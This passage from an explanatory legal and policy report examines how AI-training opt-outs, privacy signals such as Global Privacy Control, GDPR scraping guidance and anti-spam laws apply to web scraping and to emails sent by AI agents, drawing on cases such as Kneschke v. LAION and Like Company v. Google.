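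The court considered what the technology could do at the time of the download. Kneschke argued that tools such as ChatGPT can read terms of use, but Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* explains that the judges rejected this argument because such tools weren't widely established in 2021. Kneschke could also point to LAION's own software, which processed language well enough to compare captions with pictures. But heise online's *AI Training* reports that, according to the judges, matching a short description to an image doesn't show an ability to evaluate long terms of use.

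The wording was a further problem because, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* points out, the agency's clause prohibited bots, scraping and caching but never mentioned text and data mining. Software would have had to infer that mining was also forbidden.

| | Regional Court, 2024 | Higher Regional Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why LAION won | Research exception | Research exception and general exception |
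| Can plain-language terms be machine-readable? | Probably, because AI can process them | Not in the second half of 2021 |
| Weight of that answer | A remark the result didn't depend on | One of two grounds for the result |

Both courts thought that the meaning of "machine-readable" changes with technology, so their answers differ less than they seem to. Keller doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about a download in 2025, and Bird & Bird also think a plain-text refusal might now be valid. The beekeepers' sentence is also clearer than the agency's because it names artificial intelligence. Anyone who crawled their site this year would have a much weaker excuse than LAION had.

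LAION argued on appeal that a refusal counts only if software can find, understand and classify it without the risk of misinterpretation. That standard is too strict, because no software meets it for any kind of text. The more useful comparison is between the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a developer checks the terms of a million sites, 500 of which refuse AI training. Its software finds 95% of the refusals and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other sites:

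| | Sites |
|---|---|
| Refusals found | 475 |
| Refusals missed | 25 |
| Sites flagged by mistake | about 1,000 |
| Share of all sites left out | about 0.15% |

Two-thirds of the flagged sites never refused anything, but leaving them all out loses the developer only about one site in 700. LAION's argument is stronger where refusals carry conditions. Software that correctly recognises "no AI use without permission" still can't tell whether a small research project has permission, and owners use terms such as "AI" and "scraping" in different senses. Keller, who co-edits the AIPREF vocabulary, sees this as a reason for shared definitions.

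Courts elsewhere in the EU have also disagreed. In late 2024, in *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice. In October 2025, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a ban on scraping or data mining that appeared in a policy on an ordinary web page. Keller points out that neither case concerned AI training. The beekeepers' terms would probably suffice today under the Danish approach, but the Dutch approach would require the beekeepers to show that crawlers can process those terms.

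### Who has to prove what, and who can refuse

The Hamburg appeal court divided the burden of proof, which also affects an owner's chances. The developer generally has to show that nobody reserved the rights. If a refusal is found, the owner has to show that it was machine-readable at the time of the copying. Kneschke argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable tool in 2021, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The court did not decide whether developers must write their own software when standard tools can't read a refusal. This question is becoming less important because standard tools now include language models that can read terms of use.

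The appeal court was more generous about who may refuse. Kneschke could rely on the picture agency's terms, which he hadn't written, because the agency held a licence to his photograph. By the same reasoning, if Marsh licensed the honey show picture to the local newspaper, the newspaper's refusal could count as Marsh's. The court didn't decide what happens when somebody posts a picture without a licence, as the person who put Marsh's photograph on social media probably did. It also had no reason to decide what happens when a licensee's terms conflict with the photographer's wishes, a conflict that could easily arise when a hosting company refuses AI training by default.

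LAION's victory under the research exception is a greater obstacle for owners. The court accepted that LAION remained a noncommercial research organisation even though companies had given it computing power and $5,000, and some of its members worked for large technology firms. Companies may also use its dataset, but LAION's exception doesn't cover them. LAION distributes the pictures' web addresses, so a company that wants the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal basis for those copies. A valid refusal by the owner would then matter again.

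The appeal court allowed Kneschke to take the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to AFP's report on the hearing, published by Unternehmen-Heute as *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that LAION's download was a reproduction, so the dispute is over whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining.

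Koch explained that his court has to refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A few days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German judges as poised to do that, with machine-readable opt-outs among the issues. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026), a weak source, gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date. A referral would delay the result, but the EU court's answer would apply in every member state.

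### The dispute over a list of protocols

If there were an agreed list of opt-out formats, copyright owners and developers wouldn't need to argue about each one in court. The European Commission tried to produce such a list through a consultation that ran from late 2025 into 2026. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* describes the aim as a set of technically feasible and broadly accepted protocols that developers should respect when they crawl for training data. The consultation assessed seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement.

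The Commission had planned to settle the list at two workshops. Participants disagreed at the first, in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. By early September it still had no agreed list. Signatories of the code were therefore firmly committed to following robots.txt, but their commitment to other opt-out signals was uncertain.

This account of the workshops comes from an industry-funded source, *Copyright & AI* (2026). Its publisher, the Disruptive Competition Project, belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. *Copyright & AI* argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose. Its strongest objections are to TDMRep, the reservation protocol from a W3C community group, and to the protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which took over the statement of permitted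 uses once included in C2PA's format for image credentials.

The article first objects that these formats lack the approval of a formal standards body. That is true of TDMRep, and a list that included it would oblige companies to support a design they had little part in. But the code deliberately offers a second route for protocols that no standards body has adopted, if people use them widely and generally agree on them. TDMRep is not widely used, at least among the news publishers that IPTC surveyed.

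The CCIA article also objects that software routinely strips metadata from files, that anyone can alter it, and that it doesn't reliably show who owns a work. IPTC's survey of news images supports the first point, which is a good reason not to make file metadata the only accepted method. But a developer that finds "prohibited for AI/ML training" inside a picture can't justify ignoring it on the grounds that other copies have lost theirs. The ownership problem applies equally to robots.txt, which CCIA supports.

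The article favours leaving the matter to bodies such as the IETF. That would avoid seven overlapping formats, each with its own vocabulary. It would also suit AI developers, because the IETF group has missed its milestones and signatories have fewer formats to support until it finishes. Picture agencies have the opposite interest, because CEPIC's members sell licences, which become more valuable if companies have to respect the refusals in the agencies' files.

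The trade association also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. If the Commission did exclude them, the complaint has some merit, because the code requires an inclusive process. A list that the companies concerned had no chance to discuss would be easy to challenge as not "generally agreed".

### The opinion in Like Company v. Google

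The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering its first case about generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion proposes a solution to the judges but doesn't bind them, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges have begun deliberating and will rule later.

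Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton that anyone can read for free. In July 2023 it reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that somebody later asked Google's Gemini for a summary of the article. The company sued over such answers and over Gemini's training. It relied on the right that Article 15 of the copyright directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and claimed no copyright in the articles themselves.

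Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court not to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he doesn't regard training as an online use of a press publication. He added for completeness that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, but he warned in the introduction that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

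Szpunar does accept that training involves copying. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, argue that training itself isn't reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and doesn't fix anyone's protected expression. If the judges agreed, developers would need no copyright exception for training, and a refusal, which works by removing the exception, would have no effect on that step. The refusal would still matter earlier, because a company has to download works before it can train on them. LAION's download counted as a reproduction even though LAION never trained a model on the picture.

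Szpunar's advice on grounding is less favourable to Google. A chatbot that retrieves an article to answer a question can infringe the publisher's right if it reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall or a block on bots. It can also infringe if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it had taken no credible and effective measures against them.

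The only thing Rijo reports about reservations is that publishers can opt out of training, as Article 4(3) already provides. No heading in the opinion's table of contents concerns the form a refusal must take, so *LAION* remains the more important case for the beekeepers' terms. But Szpunar did reject Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to having those articles used in chatbot answers.

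If the judges follow him, a company could train on the articles of a publisher that has published no signal, because the mining exception would stay in place. But even without a signal, a press publisher would be protected from a chatbot that uses grounding to give readers a close substitute for an article.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google, but Szpunar suggested that Like Company's example probably fails. Gemini's summary described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The article mentioned no such pool, and those dimensions would give a volume of 1,875 cubic metres. A mostly invented answer reproduces little of the original. The beekeepers couldn't use this right anyway, because their advice on swarms isn't a press publication. They would have to rely on ordinary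 copyright.

### Circumvention in the United States

The distinction between reading an open page and bypassing a block matters even more in the United States, where copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4(3). American disputes over training depend mostly on fair use, a flexible exception that owners can't override by publishing a refusal. Some website owners have therefore turned to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits circumventing technological measures that effectively control access to copyrighted works. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access.

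Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI in 2025 and claimed, among other things, that OpenAI committed circumvention by crawling pages that Ziff Davis's robots.txt files disallowed. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed that claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to the lawn. The comparison fits, because robots.txt doesn't block a crawler that ignores it. Ziff Davis could still pursue its main claim, that OpenAI infringed its copyright by copying its articles.

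A file stating exactly what the owner wants has no legal force under section 1201, but a test that visitors have to pass may. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software for ticket brokers, the court thought Ticketmaster likely to succeed in arguing that its CAPTCHA controlled access to its pages. The word "effectively" in section 1201 refers to how a measure works in ordinary use, so a CAPTCHA doesn't lose its protection just because software can solve it, even if a free model on a laptop can do so in a minute.

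Two lawsuits against SerpApi, a company that sells data from Google's search results, test the limits of this reasoning. Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025, and Google sued SerpApi that December. Both complaints concern SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated programs out of its results pages. Google alleges that SerpApi gets past it by disguising automated requests as visits from ordinary users.

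These complaints don't depend on robots.txt, so Stein's reasoning doesn't dispose of them, but they raise the question of whose permission counts. Section 1201 refers to the authority of the copyright owner, and other people own most of what appears in search results. Google can answer that it licenses some of this material and has to protect it. Reddit is further removed, because its users own their posts and Google owns the barrier. But if scrapers can take Reddit posts from Google's results, they can easily get around a ban on taking them from Reddit's own site.

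A broad ruling for Google would affect researchers and small search engines as well as commercial scrapers. If any automated check on a public page counted as access control, a site could make it unlawful for them to read that page with software simply by adding a script. A narrower rule could require the barrier to protect works that its operator owns or has licensed. The beekeepers' CAPTCHA would not meet that requirement, because it protects a contact form and leaves their articles open to everyone.

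### Opting out of a dominant search engine

Even a refusal that courts would uphold is of little use to an owner who would lose too much by making it. In June 2026, Google introduced a control that lets publishers opt out of its AI search features without affecting their ordinary search rankings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that Google announced the control on the day the United Kingdom ordered the company to offer such a choice.

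The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025. It then sent publishers a questionnaire in July, with answers due by 28 August, to learn whether the control gives them a real choice. The questionnaire asked whether they planned to opt out and what would persuade them to. It also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, its two kinds of AI-written answers, into a single AI search experience.

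Suppose ten newspapers report the same council meeting, and Google shows a summary of the meeting above the ordinary links. One of the papers used to get 1,000 visits a day from Google. It loses 300 of these because some readers learn enough from the summary without clicking, but it gains 100 from the links inside the summary.

| | Visits a day |
|---|---|
| Before AI summaries | 1,000 |
| With summaries, paper stays in | 800 |
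| With summaries, paper alone opts out | about 700 |
| All ten papers opt out | up to 1,000 |

A newspaper that opts out alone loses the 100 visits from the summary's links. It doesn't recover the other 300, because Google can still write the summary from the other nine papers. All ten would do better if they refused together, but none gains by refusing first, and an agreement between competitors to refuse may break competition law. A paper with exclusive stories has more bargaining power, because Google can't get the same facts elsewhere until other papers repeat them.

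This is a competition problem because of the search engine's size. If a small search engine offered the same terms, a publisher could leave and lose only a few readers. EU law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by imposing unfair trading conditions. The publishers complain that Google uses their dependence on search to obtain material for answers that compete with their own pages. A low opt-out rate would therefore be ambiguous, since publishers might like the summaries, or might dislike them but be unable to give up the visits from search.

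Google can reply that opting out doesn't affect a publisher's ordinary search ranking, and that no publisher has a right to free prominence in a new feature. Keeping that ranking is better than having to choose between appearing in AI answers and disappearing from search. But it helps less as AI answers take over the top of the page, where people look first, because the same ranking below them brings fewer readers.

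This also affects the copyright argument in *Like Company*. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. If they can't, a right to refuse may bring them neither payment nor readers. Schrepel's test for any such relationship is whether the weaker party has "a means of saying no that is actually effective".

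Competition authorities can change the choices available to publishers, which a copyright judgment usually can't do. The British order did this by requiring a separate control for AI search. Google-Extended makes publishers accept or refuse Gemini's training and grounding together, and an authority that considered this unfair could require Google to separate the two.

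## When privacy and anti-spam law give a signal force

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) are browser settings that work in almost the same way. Each sends a refusal, as a single digit, to every website the browser contacts. Websites could lawfully ignore Do Not Track, but privacy laws in California and several other states require many companies to obey GPC.

### The same digit, with and without a law

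Unlike robots.txt, these two settings convey the visitor's wishes to the site. Do Not Track, first proposed in 2009, added the line `DNT: 1` to each request, and every major browser eventually offered it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) blames Do Not Track's failure on self-regulation, because companies could choose whether to honour it. Microsoft also gave advertisers a respectable excuse to ignore the setting when it turned it on by default in 2012, since a default doesn't show what a user wants.

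A browser with Global Privacy Control (GPC) turned on sends the header `Sec-GPC: 1`. Scripts on a page can also read the choice from the browser property `navigator.globalPrivacyControl`. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining GPC* that a server must treat any header value other than 1 as if the browser had sent nothing. People can therefore use GPC to refuse permission but not to give it.

The designers of Global Privacy Control (GPC) built it to exercise an existing legal right. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 lets Californians tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information. The law applies to companies that have at least about $25 million in annual revenue, sell or share the data of 100,000 Californians, or make at least half their revenue from selling such data. Nonprofits are exempt, so a nonprofit beekeepers' association could ignore GPC. The signal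 also doesn't opt visitors out of AI training, because a company that trains its own model on what they type isn't necessarily selling or sharing that data.

*Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026) counts twelve states that require companies to honour such signals. Rijo found other counts of eleven and eight, depending on how people count rules that states are still phasing in.

### From the browser to the advertiser

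Suppose a Californian with GPC switched on opens a recipe site that shows advertisements from 30 companies. The site has to pass the refusal on to those companies, usually in a consent string, a short code that their software can read. In the older, four-character format, `1YYN` means that the string is version 1, the site has told the visitor about the right to opt out, the visitor has opted out, and the site hasn't signed a particular industry agreement. If the site's software leaves the third character as N, advertisers that read the string will treat the visitor as if they hadn't opted out.

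Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian network addresses in 2025. About a fifth of the sites they reached offered a consent string in the older format, a newer one, or both. The table compares their results with those of two earlier studies, the first cited in Charatan's *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) and the second in Aziz and Wilson's paper.

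| Date | Sites tested | Share that responded to GPC with an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 464 sites | 12% |
| April 2024 | Sites with the newer string | 15% |
| August 2025 | 1,310 sites with the older string | 46.6% |
| August 2025 | 1,092 sites with the newer string | 47.2% |

Compliance has probably improved, but the samples differ too much to measure the improvement. An earlier study of the older string had already found 50% compliance.

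Aziz and Wilson also found that 82.7% of the advertisers in their first crawl never received a consent string. Those advertisers may still have honored GPC, because a browser sends the GPC header directly to every server it contacts, including an advertiser's, and an outsider can't see whether that server reads it.

The researchers also measured tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to another company. After they opted out, 57–64% of sites loaded fewer pixels, but only 5–7% loaded none, and 29–38% loaded at least as many as before, depending on the opt-out method. Some of the pixel companies may have contracts that let them keep processing data as a site's service provider. Those contracts are private, so the researchers couldn't count violations of the law.

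The same difficulty affects the harshest figure about a single company. Rijo cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites which found that Google ignored GPC in 86% of cases. According to Google's documentation, Google receives the signal directly and responds by showing non-personalised ads. Both accounts could be partly true, because even when Google doesn't personalise an ad, the request for it still goes out and reaches other bidders.

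### Fines, confirmations and a setting in every browser

Companies that ignore GPC can be fined, whereas no website ever faced such a penalty for ignoring Do Not Track alone. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that, according to http.dev's *Sec-GPC*, centered on its failure to process opt-outs sent through GPC. Kochar and colleagues report that the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have all brought cases over GPC. In September 2025 California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for the same failure.

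A visitor usually can't tell whether a site has honoured GPC. Since 1 January 2026, California has required businesses to display that they have processed the signal, for instance with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". The regulator had recommended such a display in its first draft in 2022, but the final version of those rules made it optional. Charatan tested the idea on 775 people and found that the message made them more aware of whether a site sold their data, provided it was prominent enough to notice. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) gives the example of Ars Technica, whose site displayed "Global Privacy Control Applied", though such a message doesn't prove that a site has honoured the signal.

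On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened formal rulemaking on further changes. The proposed rules would name GPC as a valid signal and require businesses to honour an opt-out before they load tracking technology that sells or shares data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require every browser to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure" (quoted in Orrick, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*, 2025). Browser makers must also explain how the setting works, but the Act doesn't require them to switch it on. Browser makers won't be liable if a website disregards the signal (IAPP, *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*).

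Browser defaults matter because most people keep them. In early 2026, Brave and DuckDuckGo sent Global Privacy Control (GPC) automatically, Firefox did so only in private windows, and Chrome and Safari, the two most popular browsers, didn't send it. That January, *Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki, 2026) proposed a prototype for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Apple has since added GPC to a test version of Safari. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found that it worked, but that Apple had put the checkbox in the "Advanced" tab, away from its other privacy settings, so people might never find it.

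AI assistants create a gap that the browser law won't close. A single browser can send a refusal with every request. But when someone asks an assistant to book a trip, the assistant may pass their name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent. The traveller knows only the assistant, and the protocols that connect the agents have no built-in way to pass on a privacy choice. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes that add one.

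In October 2026 the same researchers checked the documentation of 30 AI products. Of the 29 to which the question applied, 14 offered a way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising. More products, 18 of 29, offered an opt-out from model training.

### Personal data in a training set

GPC can't stop a company from scraping personal information from someone else's website. J. Marsh's browser sends the signal only to the servers it contacts, so a company that copies Marsh's name from the beekeepers' site never receives it.

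The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people even when it is public. On the beekeepers' site, it covers the members' names, and the honey show photograph if people are recognisable in it, but not the advice on swarms. A company needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases before it collects such data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI training in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

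The board thinks consent will rarely work as a legal basis, because a scraper has no contact with the people whose data it collects. It also says that neither silence nor a missing robots.txt file amounts to consent. Companies usually rely on legitimate interests instead. They have to show that their interest is lawful and real, that they need the personal data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

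A site's refusal matters at two points in this assessment. First, a company must not collect more personal data than it needs. To meet this duty, the board says, developers should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through means such as robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or the apparently abandoned ai.txt. Second, a refusal affects what people can reasonably expect, which counts when the company weighs its interests against theirs. Users can't reasonably expect their data to be used for AI development if their platform states that it doesn't allow this and uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA, but they can if the platform has no such restrictions and warns them that others may scrape their posts.

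Silence therefore isn't consent, but it can still help the company. Under the GDPR, a refusal is a strong reason against scraping, but a regulator would weigh it along with other reasons. EU copyright law differs because a valid reservation removes the exception for text and data mining. In comments published by Pinsent Masons, a lawyer named Seinen concluded that a scraper can't justify scraping merely because the content was public if the platform has set such limits and opposed AI training.

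The beekeepers' robots.txt names only GPTBot, and the examples in the board's guidelines don't settle whether that is clear opposition to crawling by other companies. Their CAPTCHA protects a contact form, so it shows little about their wishes for the other pages. The board also gives most weight to restrictions that people know about, and few members of the association will have read its robots.txt.

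In the guidelines, the board advises developers to filter out personal data that software can recognise by its format, such as telephone numbers. Oddly, a simple filter would remove a plain email address but leave the secretary's disguised one in the training set.

People can also object for themselves under Article 21 of the GDPR. They can object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, they need no reason and the company must always stop. Article 21(5) lets people using online services object "by automated means using technical specifications", but it names no specification. The W3C group developing GPC reports that the European Commission has expressed interest in adopting GPC under a proposed new article on preference signals (W3C's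 *WG New Spec*). That could help with tracking by websites, but an objection to scraping would still have to reach companies whose sites the person never visits.

For those companies, the board suggests an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. The timing matters because, as the board acknowledges, developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. But to join, a person has to tell the company who they are and which sites mention them, and repeat this for every developer they have heard of.

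The guidelines aren't final. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 for public consultation and accepted comments until 30 October. That month it also published a four-page summary for AI developers. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, describes the summary as repeating the advice to avoid such sites. Even the final guidelines won't bind courts, but they will come from the regulators who enforce the GDPR.

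### Thirty-eight opt-out processes and one deletion request

In most of the United States, someone who wants a company to stop selling their data has to find that company's form. In spring 2026, Kraczon and Sherman examined these forms for EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. They chose 15 data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), 13 social media and other technology companies, six surveillance vendors and four dating apps. Google and Meta each appear twice in the total of 38, once for their social platforms and once for their AI models.

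The two researchers drew up a list of manipulative designs from academic studies, regulators' guidance, state laws and their own experience. Each then went through every company's process separately in a private browser window, stopped just before submitting the request, and compared notes with the other. They found eight kinds of manipulative design, and gave counts for these problems:

| Problem | Companies |
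|---|---|
| Confusing or misleading language | more than 20 |
| No clear link from the privacy policy | at least 17 |
| No clear link from the homepage | at least 15 |
| Several separate forms for a full opt-out | at least 15 |
| Limits of the opt-out not clearly explained | at least 14 |
| Login or paid subscription needed | at least 11 |
| A form with no option to stop sale or sharing | 6 |
| Choices already selected | 4 |

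The data broker Epsilon, for example, required one form for "do not sell" and another for "do not share". Whitepages, which sells profiles of people, asked them for the web address of each profile they wanted removed, but kept some profiles behind a paywall. OpenAI's form let people remove personal information from ChatGPT's answers. The researchers criticise OpenAI for not saying plainly that it may already have collected the same information for training and won't remove it from its systems.

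Some of these judgements are subjective, and EPIC campaigns for stricter laws, but most of the problems in the table are easy for others to check. The researchers never submitted a request, so their audit didn't measure how many opt-outs would have worked. For *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024), Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues submitted requests to 330 sites in March 2024. In nearly 30% of attempts, the request couldn't be submitted, didn't succeed or had an unclear status. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites this as nearly 30% failing, which overstates the result because some of the unclear requests may have succeeded. Tran's team made the requests in the name of an invented Californian, whom some companies may have been unable to find in their records.

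An AI assistant could fill in opt-out forms for its user, and California lets people authorise someone else to opt out for them. But some companies include a CAPTCHA in the form, so opting out requires passing a test designed to block software.

California gives residents a much simpler way to have data brokers delete their data. Through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), launched on 1 January 2026, they can send a single request to hundreds of brokers (CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026)). If there were 500 brokers and each form took five minutes, filling in the forms by hand would take about 42 hours. Brokers have had to process the requests since August 2026 and must check the platform for new ones at least every 45 days. They must also delete any data they later acquire about the same person. By contrast, Spokeo, a broker in EPIC's audit, warns people who use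 its own form that their information may reappear.

DROP covers only data brokers, which the law defines as businesses that sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. It doesn't cover what Meta or a dating app collects from its own users, and it exempts much information from public records. A person also has to give the platform enough detail for brokers to find them. Even so, Kraczon and Sherman recommend that other states copy it. But they would prefer laws that limit what companies may collect, since people would then have less to opt out of.

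### Permission to write

Privacy law can make a company delete the secretary's address, but other laws govern whether a stranger may email it. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally requires prior consent for marketing emails to individuals, while the American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows them until the recipient objects.

| | ePrivacy Directive | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| First marketing email to a stranger | Needs prior consent if the recipient is an individual | Lawful if it is honest and gives a postal address and a way to opt out |
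| Existing customers | May receive offers of similar products until they object | No special rule |
| After an objection | The sender must stop | The sender must stop within ten business days |
| Email that promotes nothing | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |

Both laws can apply to a single advertisement sent to one person, not only to mass mailings. The European rule is less certain to cover the beekeepers, because each member state decides how far to extend the protection of individuals to organisations.

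CAN-SPAM also has a provision on harvesting, one of the few laws that give a website notice a specific legal effect. It applies when a sender used automated means to take an address from a site where the operator had posted a notice promising not to give, sell or transfer the site's addresses to anyone for sending email. The sentence the secretary would most likely write, that the association doesn't want unsolicited mail from AI agents, is a request to visitors and doesn't contain that promise. To use the provision, the association would need to add a sentence promising not to share the addresses for that purpose.

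The second sentence would still have less effect than it seems to, because under the provision, harvesting only increases the penalties for commercial emails that already break another of the Act's rules, for example by using a false sender or a misleading subject line. A marketer who harvests the secretary's address and sends an honest advertisement with a working opt-out link hasn't broken the Act. The secretary couldn't sue in any case, because only government authorities and internet access providers can.

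Since 2003, Americans have been able to refuse telemarketing calls in advance by putting their numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry. Telemarketers must remove registered numbers from their lists at least every 31 days, though charities, political campaigns and pollsters are exempt. Congress asked the FTC to consider a similar registry for email, but the agency advised against it in 2004 because spammers could have used it as a list of working addresses. Scrambling the addresses would reduce that danger, but a spammer who already had a list could still check it against the registry to find out which addresses were real.

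Mass mailings now often include one-click unsubscribe headers, which recipients don't see. One gives an address for leaving the mailing list, and another, `List-Unsubscribe-Post`, indicates that one request to that address is enough. When the recipient clicks "unsubscribe", the mail program sends the request without opening a web page. It has to use a different kind of request from the one that loads a page, because security software automatically opens links in emails to check them, and with ordinary links it was unsubscribing people who hadn't asked to leave.

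In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring these headers in marketing mail from large senders, which for Gmail are those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. The providers may reject a noncompliant sender's mail or mark it as spam. Because they can check the headers themselves, large senders have a strong reason to comply even if no regulator notices them.

### One letter from an AI agent

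Suppose two AI agents each find the secretary's address and write a single, personal email praising the swarm advice. One email sells nothing, like the AI Village's message to Rob Pike. The other also offers honey jars at a discount.

| Rule | Thank-you letter | Offer of honey jars |
|---|---|---|
| EU prior consent | Probably not covered | Covered if the secretary counts as an individual |
| CAN-SPAM | Not covered | Covered, but the first email is lawful if it follows the rules |
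| CAN-SPAM harvesting provision | Not covered | Only if the email breaks another rule and the site has the right notice |
| Do Not Call Registry | Not covered | Not covered |
| One-click unsubscribe | Not required | Required only if the sender is large enough |

These results are the same whether a person or software wrote the letters. The agents have no legal duties of their own, so any duty would fall on the people or companies that run them. The unsubscribe rule depends on volume, and a sender can't avoid it by tailoring each message, because Gmail counts messages rather than identical texts. But a sender could send Gmail users 4,000 different letters in a day, including the offer of honey jars, and stay below the threshold.

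A 1991 US law requires prior consent for most artificial-voice calls to mobile phones, whether or not they advertise anything. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Under that ruling, an agent needs permission to call Pike's mobile to thank him, but not to thank him by email. A court could disagree with the ruling, since the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts don't have to follow the commission's readings of the 1991 law.

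The GDPR comes closest to covering the written thank-you. An organisation subject to it needs a legal basis to take a named person's address from a website, even if it has nothing to sell. No later than its first message, it must also tell the person who it is, where it found the address and that they have a right to object. An agent's letter could include this information in two sentences at the end. The GDPR would probably not apply to an American nonprofit with no European operations, or to a private individual whose assistant writes a purely personal letter.

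A right to object also does little against a sender who never planned to write again. CAN-SPAM lets every company send a first advertising email, on the assumption that the recipient can stop the second. If 1,000 small companies each have an agent write to the secretary once, the secretary receives 1,000 lawful emails, and opting out of all of them wouldn't stop another company from sending its first email.
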